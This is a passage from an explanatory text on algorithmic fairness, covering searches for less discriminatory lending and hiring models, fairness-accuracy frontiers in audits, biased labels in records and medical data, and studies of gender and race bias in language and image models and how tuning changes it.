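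For *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues trained about four million models on public lending, employment and mortgage data. Among models of the same type trained on the same data, the difference between groups' selection rates often varied by about 20%, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5%. In most cases a developer could choose the model with the smallest difference in selection rates and lose very little accuracy. The main exception was one type of model on the mortgage data, where that choice might reduce accuracy by about 5%. Each model used at most 3,000 records. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands, so their models would probably differ less from one another, and retraining would do less to reduce the difference in selection rates.

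These findings matter in US discrimination law. If a lender's or employer's selection method disproportionately excludes a protected group, the company can defend it as necessary for the business. The method is still unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such alternatives almost always exist, so companies should have to look for them before using a model in employment, housing or credit.

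Companies reasonably object that such a search might never end. Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule: train another model only while the expected reduction in disparity is worth more than the cost of training. Their method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on that expected reduction. A company could show the result to a court as evidence that it had searched enough. In the researchers' experiments, after about 60 models, each additional model reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent on average.

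A company might instead argue that reducing the disparity without losing accuracy is mathematically impossible. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove that differences in base rates force this trade-off only above a certain level of performance. In the college example that level is 90% accuracy, the figure in the table for equal shares with perfect foresight. The college's best model is right only 80% of the time, so differing base rates alone don't rule out an equally accurate rule with equal shares. But using only what the college knows, the best rule with equal shares is right 70% of the time, so the college would still lose accuracy. The proof refutes the general claim that differing base rates always force a trade-off, but as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that any particular company had a better option.

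Laufer and colleagues also warn about alternative models found after the fact. With enough flexibility, a plaintiff can nearly always construct a model that beats the company's on existing records, even if only by memorising those records. A fair comparison requires data that neither side used to build or choose its model. Courts often have no such data, so Laufer and colleagues would ask whether the alternative could reasonably be expected to do better on new applicants.

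### Using a frontier in an audit

An auditor who knows the frontier can plot a model on the same chart before and after an intervention. Suppose the college starts with a worse model than the one above, and a developer changes it to narrow the gap in predicted passes.

| | Accuracy | Gap in predicted passes | Best achievable accuracy at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 74% | 30 points | 79% |
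| After the intervention | 69% | 10 points | 73% |

The change reduced accuracy by five points, which makes it a distortion if the target is the recorded results. The best rule with the same ten-point gap is right 73% of the time, only one point less than the original model, so narrowing the gap didn't require losing the other four points. A skilled developer could have improved both accuracy and the gap, since a rule with a 20-point gap can reach 76%.

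The difficulty is finding the frontier, because nobody can try every possible rule. Sharma and colleagues estimate it from soft labels, which give the probability of each outcome instead of a yes or no. If the college knows that a student has an 80% chance of passing, the best prediction is wrong 20% of the time. With c as the soft label,

lowest possible error = average of min(c, 1 − c)

To add a fairness requirement, the method uses part of the data to estimate the cut-offs for a given λ and the rest to estimate the resulting error and gap. Repeating this with different values of λ traces the curve. The method needs only the soft labels and each person's group, so an auditor doesn't have to train a model if reliable soft labels already exist.

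They tested it on simulated data, on images that many people had labelled, and on a standard set of census records. At a given level of fairness, their estimated frontier had lower error than every competing method except one, which calculates a different limit that may be out of reach for any real model. But only the simulated data had soft labels that were known to be correct. The soft labels for the census records came from another model, and the frontier will be wrong if that model's probabilities are wrong.

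### How certain is the result?

Even with perfect soft labels, the estimate is uncertain. The proof in Sharma and colleagues guarantees an error rate within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, only for samples of at least 860,000. This is a worst case, and much smaller samples may do well in practice, but an auditor should draw the frontier as a band. According to *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024), if a model's unfairness is above the band for its accuracy, a fairer model that is at least as accurate probably exists. If its unfairness is inside the band, the data can't show whether such a model exists.

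The model's position on the chart is also uncertain, especially when one group is small. With 100 people in each group and about half of them selected, an auditor could reliably detect a gap in selection rates only if it were at least about 20 percentage points, using the rule of 2.8 standard errors. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises audits that compare a single figure with a fixed threshold, because they raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara's alternative includes calculating the smallest disparity an audit could detect for a given group size.

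An auditor can also test for a better alternative without estimating the whole frontier, as Auerbach and colleagues did for the hospital. One convincing alternative shows that a model can be improved, however crude the search that found it. Failing to find one proves much less, because the search may have been too weak. Auditors could cheat by splitting the data repeatedly until they get the result they want. To make this harder, Auerbach and colleagues combine the results of several random splits and apply a stricter standard of significance to the median.

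Missing outcomes cause a more serious problem. A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so the records don't show how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid. If the lender's decisions depended only on recorded facts, and applicants of every kind had some chance of a loan, an auditor can estimate the frontier by giving more weight to borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants. Otherwise, many different frontiers fit the same data.

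Liu and colleagues define accuracy as the share of correct predictions and fairness as equal selection rates. Under these definitions, they show that an auditor can sometimes establish that a model is not on the frontier between accuracy and fairness, even without knowing what the rejected applicants would have done. In those cases, they can construct a single alternative model that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They have not yet published an application to real data.

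## What if the data used to measure accuracy are biased?

The scores and frontiers described so far treat the recorded outcomes as correct. In the course example, one person suspected that examiners had marked group B too harshly. If that person is right, an auditor who compares the model's predictions with the records can do every calculation correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Two worlds with the same records

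In the records, 30% of group B pass. The marking may have been fair, so that 30% deserved to pass, or 50% may have deserved to pass and examiners wrongly failed 40% of them, which also leaves 30%. If the target is the result each student deserved, the Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better) ranks the two edits differently in these two cases.

| Prediction for group B | Brier score if 30% deserved to pass | Brier score if 50% deserved to pass |
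|---|---|---|
| 20% (before any edit) | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 30% (first edit) | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 50% (second edit) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If 30% deserved to pass, the second edit gives the worst of the three predictions and is a distortion. If 50% deserved to pass, it gives the best and is a correction. An auditor who scores the predictions against the records will get the same scores in either case, shown in the middle column.

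More records would only measure the 30% more precisely, and more detailed records wouldn't help either. Suppose the records show that a share s of some type of student in group B passed. Fair marking and a true pass rate of s would produce that figure, but so would a true pass rate of s/0.6 and examiners who wrongly fail 40% of deserving students. The same is true for every type of student at once, so any statistic an auditor computes from the records would be the same in both cases.

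The records can never prove that the marking was biased, and at most they can rule out extreme amounts of bias. Suppose 80% of the best-prepared students in group B passed. If examiners failed deserving students in that group at random, they can't have failed more than 20% of them. But this limit doesn't apply if examiners were harsher on some deserving students than on others, as they may have been.

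Fairness metrics don't reliably detect biased data. Hinnefeld and Mammo (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, tested six of them on data about 130,000 Americans, each scored on how likely they were to sign up for a state agency's services. The researchers treated these scores as the truth and then added bias, for example by requiring a score of 0.7 for a positive label for black people but only 0.3 for white people. The groups' true rates differed in these data, and all six metrics reported substantial bias before the researchers had added any. Most of the metrics barely reacted to the biased labels. They did better when the researchers made the true rates equal, but an auditor usually doesn't know whether the true rates are equal.

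### How records become biased

Harsh marking is an example of label bias, a systematic error in recorded outcomes that differs between groups. Hinnefeld and Mammo give another example from schools. Black and Latino children are more likely than white children to be suspended for similar behaviour, so a model trained on suspension records will overstate how often they misbehave.

With selection bias, each recorded outcome may be right, but the cases in the data differ from the cases of interest. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The administration used a model to choose whom to audit, and the model's data relied heavily on tips from the public. If people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch citizens for the same conduct,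 the data would contain too many foreign fraudsters even if every recorded fraud were real.

Biased sampling and biased labeling can cancel out in the recorded rates. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) describes such a case, which can be illustrated with a group of 400 people, 100 of whom truly qualify for something. Two thirds of the unqualified people never enter the data, which leaves 100 of them alongside the 100 qualified people. A biased assessor then marks half of the qualified people as unqualified. The records now show 50 qualified people out of 200, or 25%, which is the true rate. Equal recorded rates in two groups therefore don't prove that the data are sound.

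A lender has no repayment records for the applicants it rejected. Data that are missing because of the decisions themselves are known as selective labels. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, point out that selective labels make errors against qualified people especially hard to fix. A lender that wrongly approves someone will eventually see the default, but it never sees the repayments that would have shown that a rejection was a mistake.

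### When a fairness requirement undoes the bias

Blum and Stangl proved that a developer can sometimes recover the best classifier from biased data by requiring equal true positive rates across groups, without measuring or correcting the bias. Researchers call this fairness requirement equal opportunity.

Their model starts from the best possible classifier for the true outcomes. It predicts a pass for the same share of each group, and it is wrong about any given person with probability η. Group A's data are accurate. Group B, which makes up a share r of the population, loses some cases first: people who truly pass stay in the data with probability β₁, and people who truly fail stay with probability β₀. Each remaining true pass then becomes a recorded failure with probability ν. The theorem concerns the classifiers that have equal true positive rates on these biased data. Among them, the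 one with the fewest recorded errors is the best classifier for the true outcomes, provided that

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₁ − ηβ₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − η(1 − 2ν)β₁] > 0

The developer gets a classifier that predicts failure for everyone if the first condition fails, or a pass for everyone if the second fails. Both conditions hold whenever group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, even if the bias is severe. The theorem assumes unlimited data.

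Suppose half of each group at the college are strong students and half are weak, and under fair marking 80% of strong students and 20% of weak ones would pass. So both groups have a true pass rate of 50%. Examiners mark group A fairly but fail 40% of the group B students who deserve to pass. In the records, 48% of B's strong students and 12% of its weak ones pass, or 30% overall. A developer who simply fits the records will predict failure for everyone in B, because even B's strong students are recorded as failing slightly more often than passing.

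| Rule, with groups of equal size | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against fair marking |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a pass for strong students in A and nobody in B | 75% | 65% |
| Predict a pass for strong students in both groups | 74% | 80% |

Equal opportunity excludes the first rule, which correctly predicts 80% of the recorded passes in A and none in B, but it allows the second. The examiners failed deserving students in B at random, so strong students still make up 80% of the recorded passes there, as in A. A developer could also satisfy equal opportunity by predicting failure for everyone, but that would cause many errors in A, where the records are reliable.

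Judged by the records, imposing equal opportunity costs one percentage point of accuracy. Judged by fair marking, it gains 15.

A developer who also required equal recorded false positive rates would reject the second rule, which is the best one. Its recorded false positive rate is 20% in A and 37% in B, because many of B's recorded failures deserved to pass. Under fair marking, both rates are 20%. Liao and Naghizadeh likewise found that when examiners wrongly fail qualified people in the disadvantaged group, a rule trained to equalise selection rates or true positive rates still equalises them on the true outcomes, but a rule trained to equalise false positive rates does not.

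*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) extended the theorem to let the classifier's error rate vary from person to person, up to a limit, as long as the groups' true rates are equal. It also showed that in the original setting the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. The proof relies on the fact that this kind of bias changes the recorded chances of passing but not their order. In the college, the recorded chance for each student in B is 60% of what it would be under fair marking, so a cut-off of 30% on the recorded chances selects the same students as a cut-off of 50% on the true ones.

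An auditor can't determine from any of this whether the marking was fair. The theorem assumes that both groups have the same true pass rate, which is what the registrar and the examiners' critic disagree about. Blum and Stangl note that a developer can work out ν by comparing the groups' recorded rates, but that calculation uses the same assumption. If the marking was fair and B's strong students really pass only 48% of the time, the requirement just makes the college's predictions one point less accurate.

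### The trade-off on better data

The same classifier can show a trade-off between fairness and accuracy on one set of data and none on another. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, proved this for a case where the labels are right but the other information about one group is poorer. Test scores, for instance, may be a noisier guide to ability for students who had fewer opportunities to prepare. This makes it harder to tell which of those students will pass, and equalising true positive rates reduces accuracy on the existing data. They showed that there are always some ideal data on which the same fair classifier is also the most accurate.

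The existence of such ideal data is a weak defence of a particular edit. If such data always exist, a developer can appeal to them however inaccurate the fair classifier looks, so the developer also needs a reason to think that they resemble the world. A more practical result in the same paper gives conditions under which collecting more information about people reduces the trade-off between fairness and accuracy on real data.

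Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), used simulation to test how label bias affects measured accuracy, since nobody has the unbiased labels for most real datasets. In one experiment they took the COMPAS data on reoffending, treated the recorded outcomes as true, and removed cases until both groups had the same reoffending rate. They then corrupted the labels and trained several classifiers on them. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored against the corrupted labels but more accurate when scored against the original ones, and this advantage grew with the amount of label bias.

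When the researchers left the groups' rates unequal, however, equalising selection rates made predictions less accurate at first, and helped only after they had added a lot of label bias. Under selection bias, two of the fairness methods overcorrected and became unfair to the other group, because they used the skewed training data to decide how much to adjust. A method that enforced fairness on a separate, representative set of unlabelled cases avoided this.

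In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) found the same reversal in real data that closely resemble the course example. The data cover 856 students, each with an actual school result and a human's prediction of it. They trained models on the human predictions and applied ten methods for making models fairer. Greater fairness came with lower accuracy when they tested the models against other human predictions, but with higher accuracy when they used the students' actual results. The methods that seemed to have the best trade-off on the human predictions did worse on the actual results.

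This is the best evidence of the three that the reversal happens outside theory and simulation, but it comes from one small dataset. Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that the actual results may also contain some bias. People's guesses about students are probably more biased than most official records, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

### Where the repair fails

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested how well the recovery works when data are limited and assumptions are broken. They generated artificial people with three characteristics each, deleted some of the minority group's positive cases, and trained models under the constraint that true and false positive rates be equal across groups. This constraint is stricter than equal opportunity, but Blum and Stangl had proved that it also works when missing cases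 are the only bias. The researchers measured how often each model agreed with the best possible classifier.

The average agreement was 84% with 300 training examples, 94% with 3,000, and 98% with 30,000. Even with 3,000 examples, a model without the fairness requirement did better when no more than 20% of the minority's positive cases were missing. The models had only seven parameters, so more complex ones would probably need more data.

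Unequal base rates did more damage, even with 30,000 examples. When the true rate was 80% in the majority and 50% in the minority, agreement for the minority fell to 42%, which is worse than tossing a coin. This happened because, when the groups' true rates differ, the best classifier generally has a different true positive rate for each group, so requiring equal true positive rates excludes it.

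Unequal label noise has a similar effect. Suppose the best classifier labels everyone correctly and puts half of each group in the positive class, but random errors flip 40% of the majority's labels in the data and 20% of the minority's. The best classifier then appears to have a true positive rate of 60% for the majority and 80% for the minority. Requiring equal rates rules it out, and in the experiments agreement for the minority fell as the difference in noise between the groups grew. This doesn't contradict Blum and Stangl's theorem, which covers examiners who fail deserving students in group B but not random errors in both directions at rates that differ between groups. A developer therefore has to know what kind of error the labels contain before relying on the theorem.

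### Two medical cases

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, first drew wide attention to the hospital algorithm that Auerbach and colleagues tried to improve. The algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs, and it worked well by that standard, because black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs.

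But black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Around the cut-off for automatic enrolment, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, in part because they had poorer access to care, so a model that accurately predicted their costs understated their needs. The researchers estimated that removing the gap in illness between patients with the same score would raise black patients' share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

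Favier and colleagues call this label bias, because cost was a faulty record of health. An auditor with only the cost data would have found the model well calibrated and reported any change that raised black patients' scores as a loss of accuracy. Favier and colleagues add that enrolling equal shares of each group wouldn't necessarily fix the error. The developer has to raise the scores of the right patients, and the cost data don't identify them.

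In the other case, the outcomes were much more reliable, but one of the inputs was not. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (2024), Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson studied 77,836 adults in the southern United States who had never had colorectal cancer. Doctors use a family history of cancer to decide who is at high risk. The researchers found that a reported family history predicted cancer better for white participants than for black ones, which fits other evidence that these histories are less reliably documented for black patients.

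One study compared a model that used the standard risk factors with one that also used race. The model without race underestimated black participants' risk. A likely reason is that it gave "no known family history" the same weight for everyone, although for black participants it more often meant that nobody had recorded the history. Adding race improved the predictions and put more black participants in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

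Many people would call removing race from a medical model debiasing, and there are ethical and historical arguments for removing it. In this case, removing it would have made the predictions less accurate for the group the change was meant to protect. Race is a crude correction, since it adjusts for the average quality of a group's records and can't restore any one patient's missing history. But the researchers could at least detect the problem by comparing predictions with later cancer diagnoses. Comparing the hospital's predictions with later costs could never have revealed its problem, because the cost data were themselves biased.

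### When machines supply the labels

Accurate labels are expensive, so developers increasingly let other models produce them. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, show how this can affect an audit of models that outline vertebrae and discs in neck scans. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which compares the model's outline with the labelled one and equals 1 when they match exactly. In the public dataset they used, experts had checked about 40% of the labels, and a model trained on those expert labels had produced the rest.

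The researchers scored one model's outlines for 76 scans against two sets of labels. The average score was 0.897 against expert labels and 0.973 against labels from a second model, which they had trained on expert labels in the same way. The two models shared some training examples and made similar mistakes, so the higher score mainly measured how much they agreed with each other.

The machine labels also changed the result of the fairness audit. With expert labels, none of 63 statistical tests found a significant difference by sex, race or age, but with machine labels 11 did, all for age. Yet the gap between age groups had shrunk from 2.7 points to 0.6 on a 100-point scale. The scores had become so uniform that the tests could detect a difference too small to matter to patients. An auditor who reported only whether a gap was significant would have wrongly concluded that the model was unfair.

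Biased labels can also make a growing gap look like a shrinking one. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) used 30,000 pictures of faces, among other test material. They shrank the labelled outlines of the faces for a chosen share of the women and left the men's unchanged. Then they trained a model on the altered data and compared its accuracy for men and women.

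| Share of women's outlines that the researchers shrank | Gap measured against the altered labels | Gap measured against the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

The model was learning to draw women's faces too small, which brought it closer to the altered labels, which had the same fault. Someone with only those labels would conclude that the model had become slightly fairer.

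Parikh and colleagues also propose a way to look for label bias without clean labels. They train a model on most of the images, have it outline the rest, and count the pixels where its confident predictions differ from the labels. When none of the women's outlines were altered, the suspected error rate was about 3% for both sexes. When half of them were altered, it was 15% for women and still about 3% for men.

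The method works here because the model can learn from the men's outlines and from the many women's outlines that are still correct. When the researchers shrank all the women's outlines, the model learned the error and the warning signal weakened. High disagreement can also mean that one group's images are harder. In a set of skin images, the suspected error rate was 27% for darker skin and 14% for lighter skin before the researchers had changed anything. An auditor can use the method to find suspect labels, but someone still has to check them.

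### What can break the tie

To find out whether the college's records are biased, an auditor needs information from outside them. One source is an outcome closer to what the college cares about, just as illness is closer than cost to a patient's needs. The college might look at how students do in the next course, which different examiners mark. If students from group B who barely passed the first course do much better in the second than students from group A with the same marks, that suggests the first course's examiners marked group B harshly. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the college won't see how the students it failed would have done.

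Blum and Stangl cite evidence from criminal justice that groups with similar rates of some offences can have very different arrest rates. If an audit uses arrests for those offences as its labels, differences in policing could therefore look like differences in behaviour.

Random assignment can help with selective labels. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull use the fact that New York City assigns bail judges to cases more or less at random. Courts learn only about the misconduct of defendants who are released, but some judges release many more people than others. Suppose that among judges who release 70% of defendants, 20% of those released miss a court date or commit another offence, and that among judges who release 90%, 24% do. Because the judges see similar defendants, a researcher can extend this trend to a release rate of 100% and estimate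 that 26% of defendants would miss a court date or commit another offence if everyone were released.

By making such estimates for each race, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull could test an algorithm on all defendants, including those whom judges had detained. The algorithm recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, even though its training data did not include race. The method depends on extending the line correctly, which is safest when some judges release nearly everyone. It also does not correct label bias. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, the misconduct figures will still be too high for black defendants.

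The college could use random assignment too. If it gives each examiner a random batch of group B's papers, and some examiners pass 20% while others pass 45%, the marks clearly depend on the examiner, though this wouldn't show which examiners were right.

An auditor who can't measure the bias can still calculate how much of it would reverse the verdict. For group B, a prediction of 50% beats one of 30% if the true pass rate is above 40%, the point halfway between them. If examiners wrongly fail a share ν of deserving students and make no other errors, then

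true pass rate = 0.30 / (1 − ν)

which exceeds 40% when ν is above 25%. The second edit is therefore better than the first only if examiners wrongly failed more than a quarter of the deserving students in group B. People who disagree about the edit can now argue about that figure, which is a more useful dispute than whether the records are "biased". Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020) developed a similar analysis for fairness metrics. As Liao and Naghizadeh describe it, they examine how a model's measured fairness would change if the records had wrongly classed some unqualified people in the advantaged group as qualified.

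The most direct check is to have experts relabel a sample. The college could take a random sample of group B's failed papers and give them to examiners who don't know the students' groups or first marks. If the original marking was fair, hardly any of these papers should pass. If examiners had wrongly failed a quarter of the deserving students, one failed paper in seven should pass, and if they had failed 40% of them, two in seven should. By the rule of 2.8 standard errors, about 80 papers would be enough to distinguish two in seven from one in seven. The college should also re-mark some of group B's passing papers and some of group A's papers, in case the first examiners were too generous to anyone.

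Such a check takes little work compared with most of the statistical analysis in an audit, but its reliability depends on the second examiners. If they share the first examiners' prejudices and can guess a student's group from handwriting or style, they will confirm the original marks. For some outcomes, no expert can supply a better label. For example, nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

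## What has been found when language models are tuned to be less biased?

Good outside data exist for some questions about groups of people. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the share of women and of several racial groups in hundreds of occupations, and researchers often use these figures as a target when they test how language models describe workers. They have also tested how debiasing affects factual answers about groups, usually with a published record as the target. Other tests look at how post-training changes hiring decisions, where people disagree about what the target should be.

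### Descriptions of workers

In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2026), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, using default sampling settings and giving no instructions about balance. They compared over 1.5 million profiles with the official figures for 2023.

Most of the models gave nearly everyone in a job the same gender. In the median occupation, all of DeepSeek's and Mistral's workers had the same gender, as did 99% of GPT-4's and 89% of Gemini's. That gender usually matched the real majority, but in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation it didn't. In 20 of those 27, the model replaced a male majority with a female one. Women are 23% of American chefs, for instance, but each of the four models described mostly female chefs. Women made up 85% of Gemini's software developers,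 compared with 20% of real ones.

The errors on race were larger. Averaged over models and occupations, the share of white workers was 31 percentage points too low and the share of Black workers 9 points too low, while the Hispanic share was 17 points too high and the Asian share 12 points too high. Part of the shortfall for white workers may come from how workers were counted. In the official categories, one person can count as both white and Hispanic, but the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of their workers. That difference can't explain why 99.9% of Gemini's housekeepers were Hispanic. A varied mix of races can also be inaccurate. Within a typical occupation, Gemini's mix was about as varied as the real workforce's, yet it understated the share of white workers by more than any other model.

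Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, used stories instead of profiles. They asked ten models for the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation, and inferred the main character's gender from the name. At least 80% of the main characters were women in 35 occupations and men in only 5. On average, the share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points below the labour statistics, depending on the model.

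The order of the jobs was much more conventional. For all ten models, ranking the occupations by the share of men in the stories gave an order closer to people's ratings of how male each job seems than to the labour statistics. The difference was sometimes slight. For two occupations picked at random, GPT-4o's stories matched the ratings on which was more male about 78% of the time, and the statistics 77% of the time. For Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, the figures were 86% and 81%.

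Image generators have erred in the opposite direction. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, made 8,000 images of people in 20 jobs with four generations of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, and used software to classify each person as a man or a woman. Women make up about half the workers in these jobs on average, but 76.4% of the images showed men. Only 31% of the third generation's hair stylists were women, compared with 92% of real ones. Newer generations weren't reliably closer to the official figures. Women's share was too low by 27 percentage points in the first generation, 31 in the third and 20 in the fourth. The classification was rough (a researcher who checked 50 images disagreed with the software on two), but errors at that rate couldn't produce gaps this large.

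### Why some studies find exaggerated gaps and others too many women

Both findings can be true of the same model. In this invented example, the figures are the share of women in five jobs.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 | Job 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real workforce | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| First model | 0% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 100% | 50% |
| Second model | 0% | 60% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 71% |

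Both models exaggerate the differences between jobs. The first has the right share of women overall, but the second has too many. A researcher who measures the spread between jobs will report exaggerated stereotypes in both models, and one who measures the average will report too many women in the second. Neither model gives a job with more women in reality a smaller share of women than a job with fewer, so a researcher who looks only at the ranking will conclude that the stereotypes haven't changed.

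The text models in the two studies above look like the second model in the table. This would explain why the errors in favour of women so often appeared in jobs like chef, where women are a sizeable minority, while truck drivers and electricians stayed male. Stable Diffusion looks more like a model shifted in the opposite direction.

The same dataset can show women as overrepresented or underrepresented, depending on the calculation. Van der Linden and colleagues found that women were slightly overrepresented on average across occupations. But when they fitted one curve to the results of all four models and read it at the median occupation, where about 36% of workers are women, the models' share of women was 6.1 percentage points too low. When they fitted each model separately, three had 7 to 11 points too many women at that occupation and Gemini had 7.6 too few, even though Gemini was the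 model that made most engineers and software developers women. When most of a model's shares are close to 0% or 100%, a summary figure depends heavily on how the researcher calculates it, so the figures for individual jobs are a better guide.

The cause of the shift towards women is less certain. Chen and colleagues suggest post-training, noting that 82% of the main characters were men when they ran the same test on GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released before such training was common. This comparison is suggestive, but GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, training text and much else.

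*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models. It used sentences in which "he" or "she" could refer to either of two workers, and measured how much the pronoun changed the model's choice of occupation. Instruction training made these biases somewhat smaller, but in two model families, Mistral and Falcon, the biases before and after training had a correlation above 0.98 across occupations. This fits the general picture, in which post-training changes the size of the bias more than it changes which jobs the model treats as male or female. However, resolving a pronoun is a different task from inventing a character, so the result doesn't show where the extra women in stories come from.

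### Tuning a model towards real or equal shares

A developer who wants to change these shares directly has to choose a target share for each job. Shrestha and Srinivasan scored models against both an even split and the labour statistics. They also tuned models towards each of these targets and tested them on jobs left out of the training.

An even split was much easier to reach than the real shares. In three older models from the BERT family, which fill in missing words instead of writing text, tuning towards an even split removed more than 98% of the measured deviation from each, while the main method for matching the real shares removed 60% to 67%. This is probably because a model can produce an even split by ignoring the job, whereas matching the real shares means getting a different figure right for each job, including jobs the tuning never covered. With Llama 3.1 8B, tuning towards the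 real shares cut the deviation from 0.118 to 0.051.

Shrestha and Srinivasan found that untuned Llama models looked unbiased when compared with an even split, which is hard to reconcile with the stories that Chen and colleagues collected. Both groups tested Llama 3.2 3B, and in its stories the share of men was on average 20 points below the labour statistics. The results probably differ because the groups measured bias differently. Shrestha and Srinivasan compared the probabilities that the model assigned to sentences they had written, such as one with a male word and one with a female word, while Chen and colleagues counted the characters that the model invented. A developer who sets a target therefore also has to specify which outputs should match it.

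In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) tuned four small models on 39 British and American occupations, towards either the official gender shares or an even split. They then tested each model with 100 prompts per occupation that asked directly for a gender, followed by 100 that asked for a story about a day in the worker's life. The table gives one model's average error for the American occupations, in percentage points.

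| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Error against real shares, asked directly | Error against an even split, asked directly | Error against an even split, in stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 13 | 31 | 38 |
| Fine-tuned on examples in the target proportions | 25 | 5 | 37 |
| Trained on preferences between pairs of answers | 18 | 50 | 36 |
| New method | 9 | 6 | 38 |

The untuned model was closer to the real shares than to an even split, but untuned models also tended to exaggerate the real gaps. In one model's outputs, women were 8% of software developers, compared with 21% in the official figures.

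After preference training, all four models gave every worker in a given job the same gender, which is an error of 50 points against an even split, the largest possible. Jiang and colleagues explain that preference training pushes a model towards a single best answer, which is the wrong goal when the target is a mixture. Developers of commercial chatbots rely heavily on human preferences, so the same process might help explain why GPT-4 and others gave nearly everyone in a job the same gender, though none of these researchers tested that.

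The new method avoids the problem by splitting the task. Before it answers, the model produces a hidden marker that stands for "male" or "female". One part of the training makes the markers appear in the target proportions, and another makes the answer agree with its marker. The method worked well when the researchers asked for a gender directly, but hardly at all for gender in stories. A company that tuned a model this way could truthfully report a nearly even split while the stories its customers read stayed almost as lopsided as before.

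Neither method determines which target a developer should choose, and Jiang and colleagues say that this has to depend on the use. Both methods do require the developer to enter a target share for every job, so an auditor who obtained those numbers would know exactly what the change was meant to achieve.

### Factual questions about groups

In 2024, Google's Gemini image generator drew widespread criticism for depicting Nazi soldiers as people of colour. Varying the race of the people in a picture is reasonable when a user asks for "a doctor", because the request leaves race open. It produces errors when a user asks for soldiers of Nazi Germany, because the historical record limits how they can be accurately shown.

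Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, trace this and similar mistakes to a failure to separate fair differentiation from harmful prejudice. In another of their examples, Anthropic's Claude answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. The paper sorts tests of bias into three kinds. A descriptive question asks about the world as it is, such as which of two countries had a higher percentage of Christians in 2010. A normative question asks what should happen, and its answer depends on stated values. A correlation test, such as asking a model to complete "The woman worked as", doesn't specify whether the answer should match the world as it is or as it should be. Most of the job description studies above are correlation tests until the researcher chooses which of the two the answer should match.

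Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 questions. Four sets are descriptive and cover religion, occupations, American discrimination law and asylum claims. The other four are normative, with questions such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party, or whether there should be more effort to recruit Black management analysts. In each set, half the questions require distinguishing between two groups and half require treating them the same. The model can name either group or choose a third option, usually that there is no relevant difference.

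The researchers score the answers in two ways:

DiffAware = correct distinctions / all questions that call for a distinction

CtxtAware = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where none is called for)

A model needs to do well on both DiffAware and CtxtAware. One that named a group in every case could score high on DiffAware but poorly on CtxtAware, and one that named a group only in the most obvious cases would do the reverse.

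| Out of 1,000 questions of each type | Before the instruction | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct distinctions where the groups differ | 600 | 300 |
| Wrong distinctions where they don't | 200 | 50 |
| DiffAware | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| CtxtAware | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Correct answers overall | 70% | 62.5% |

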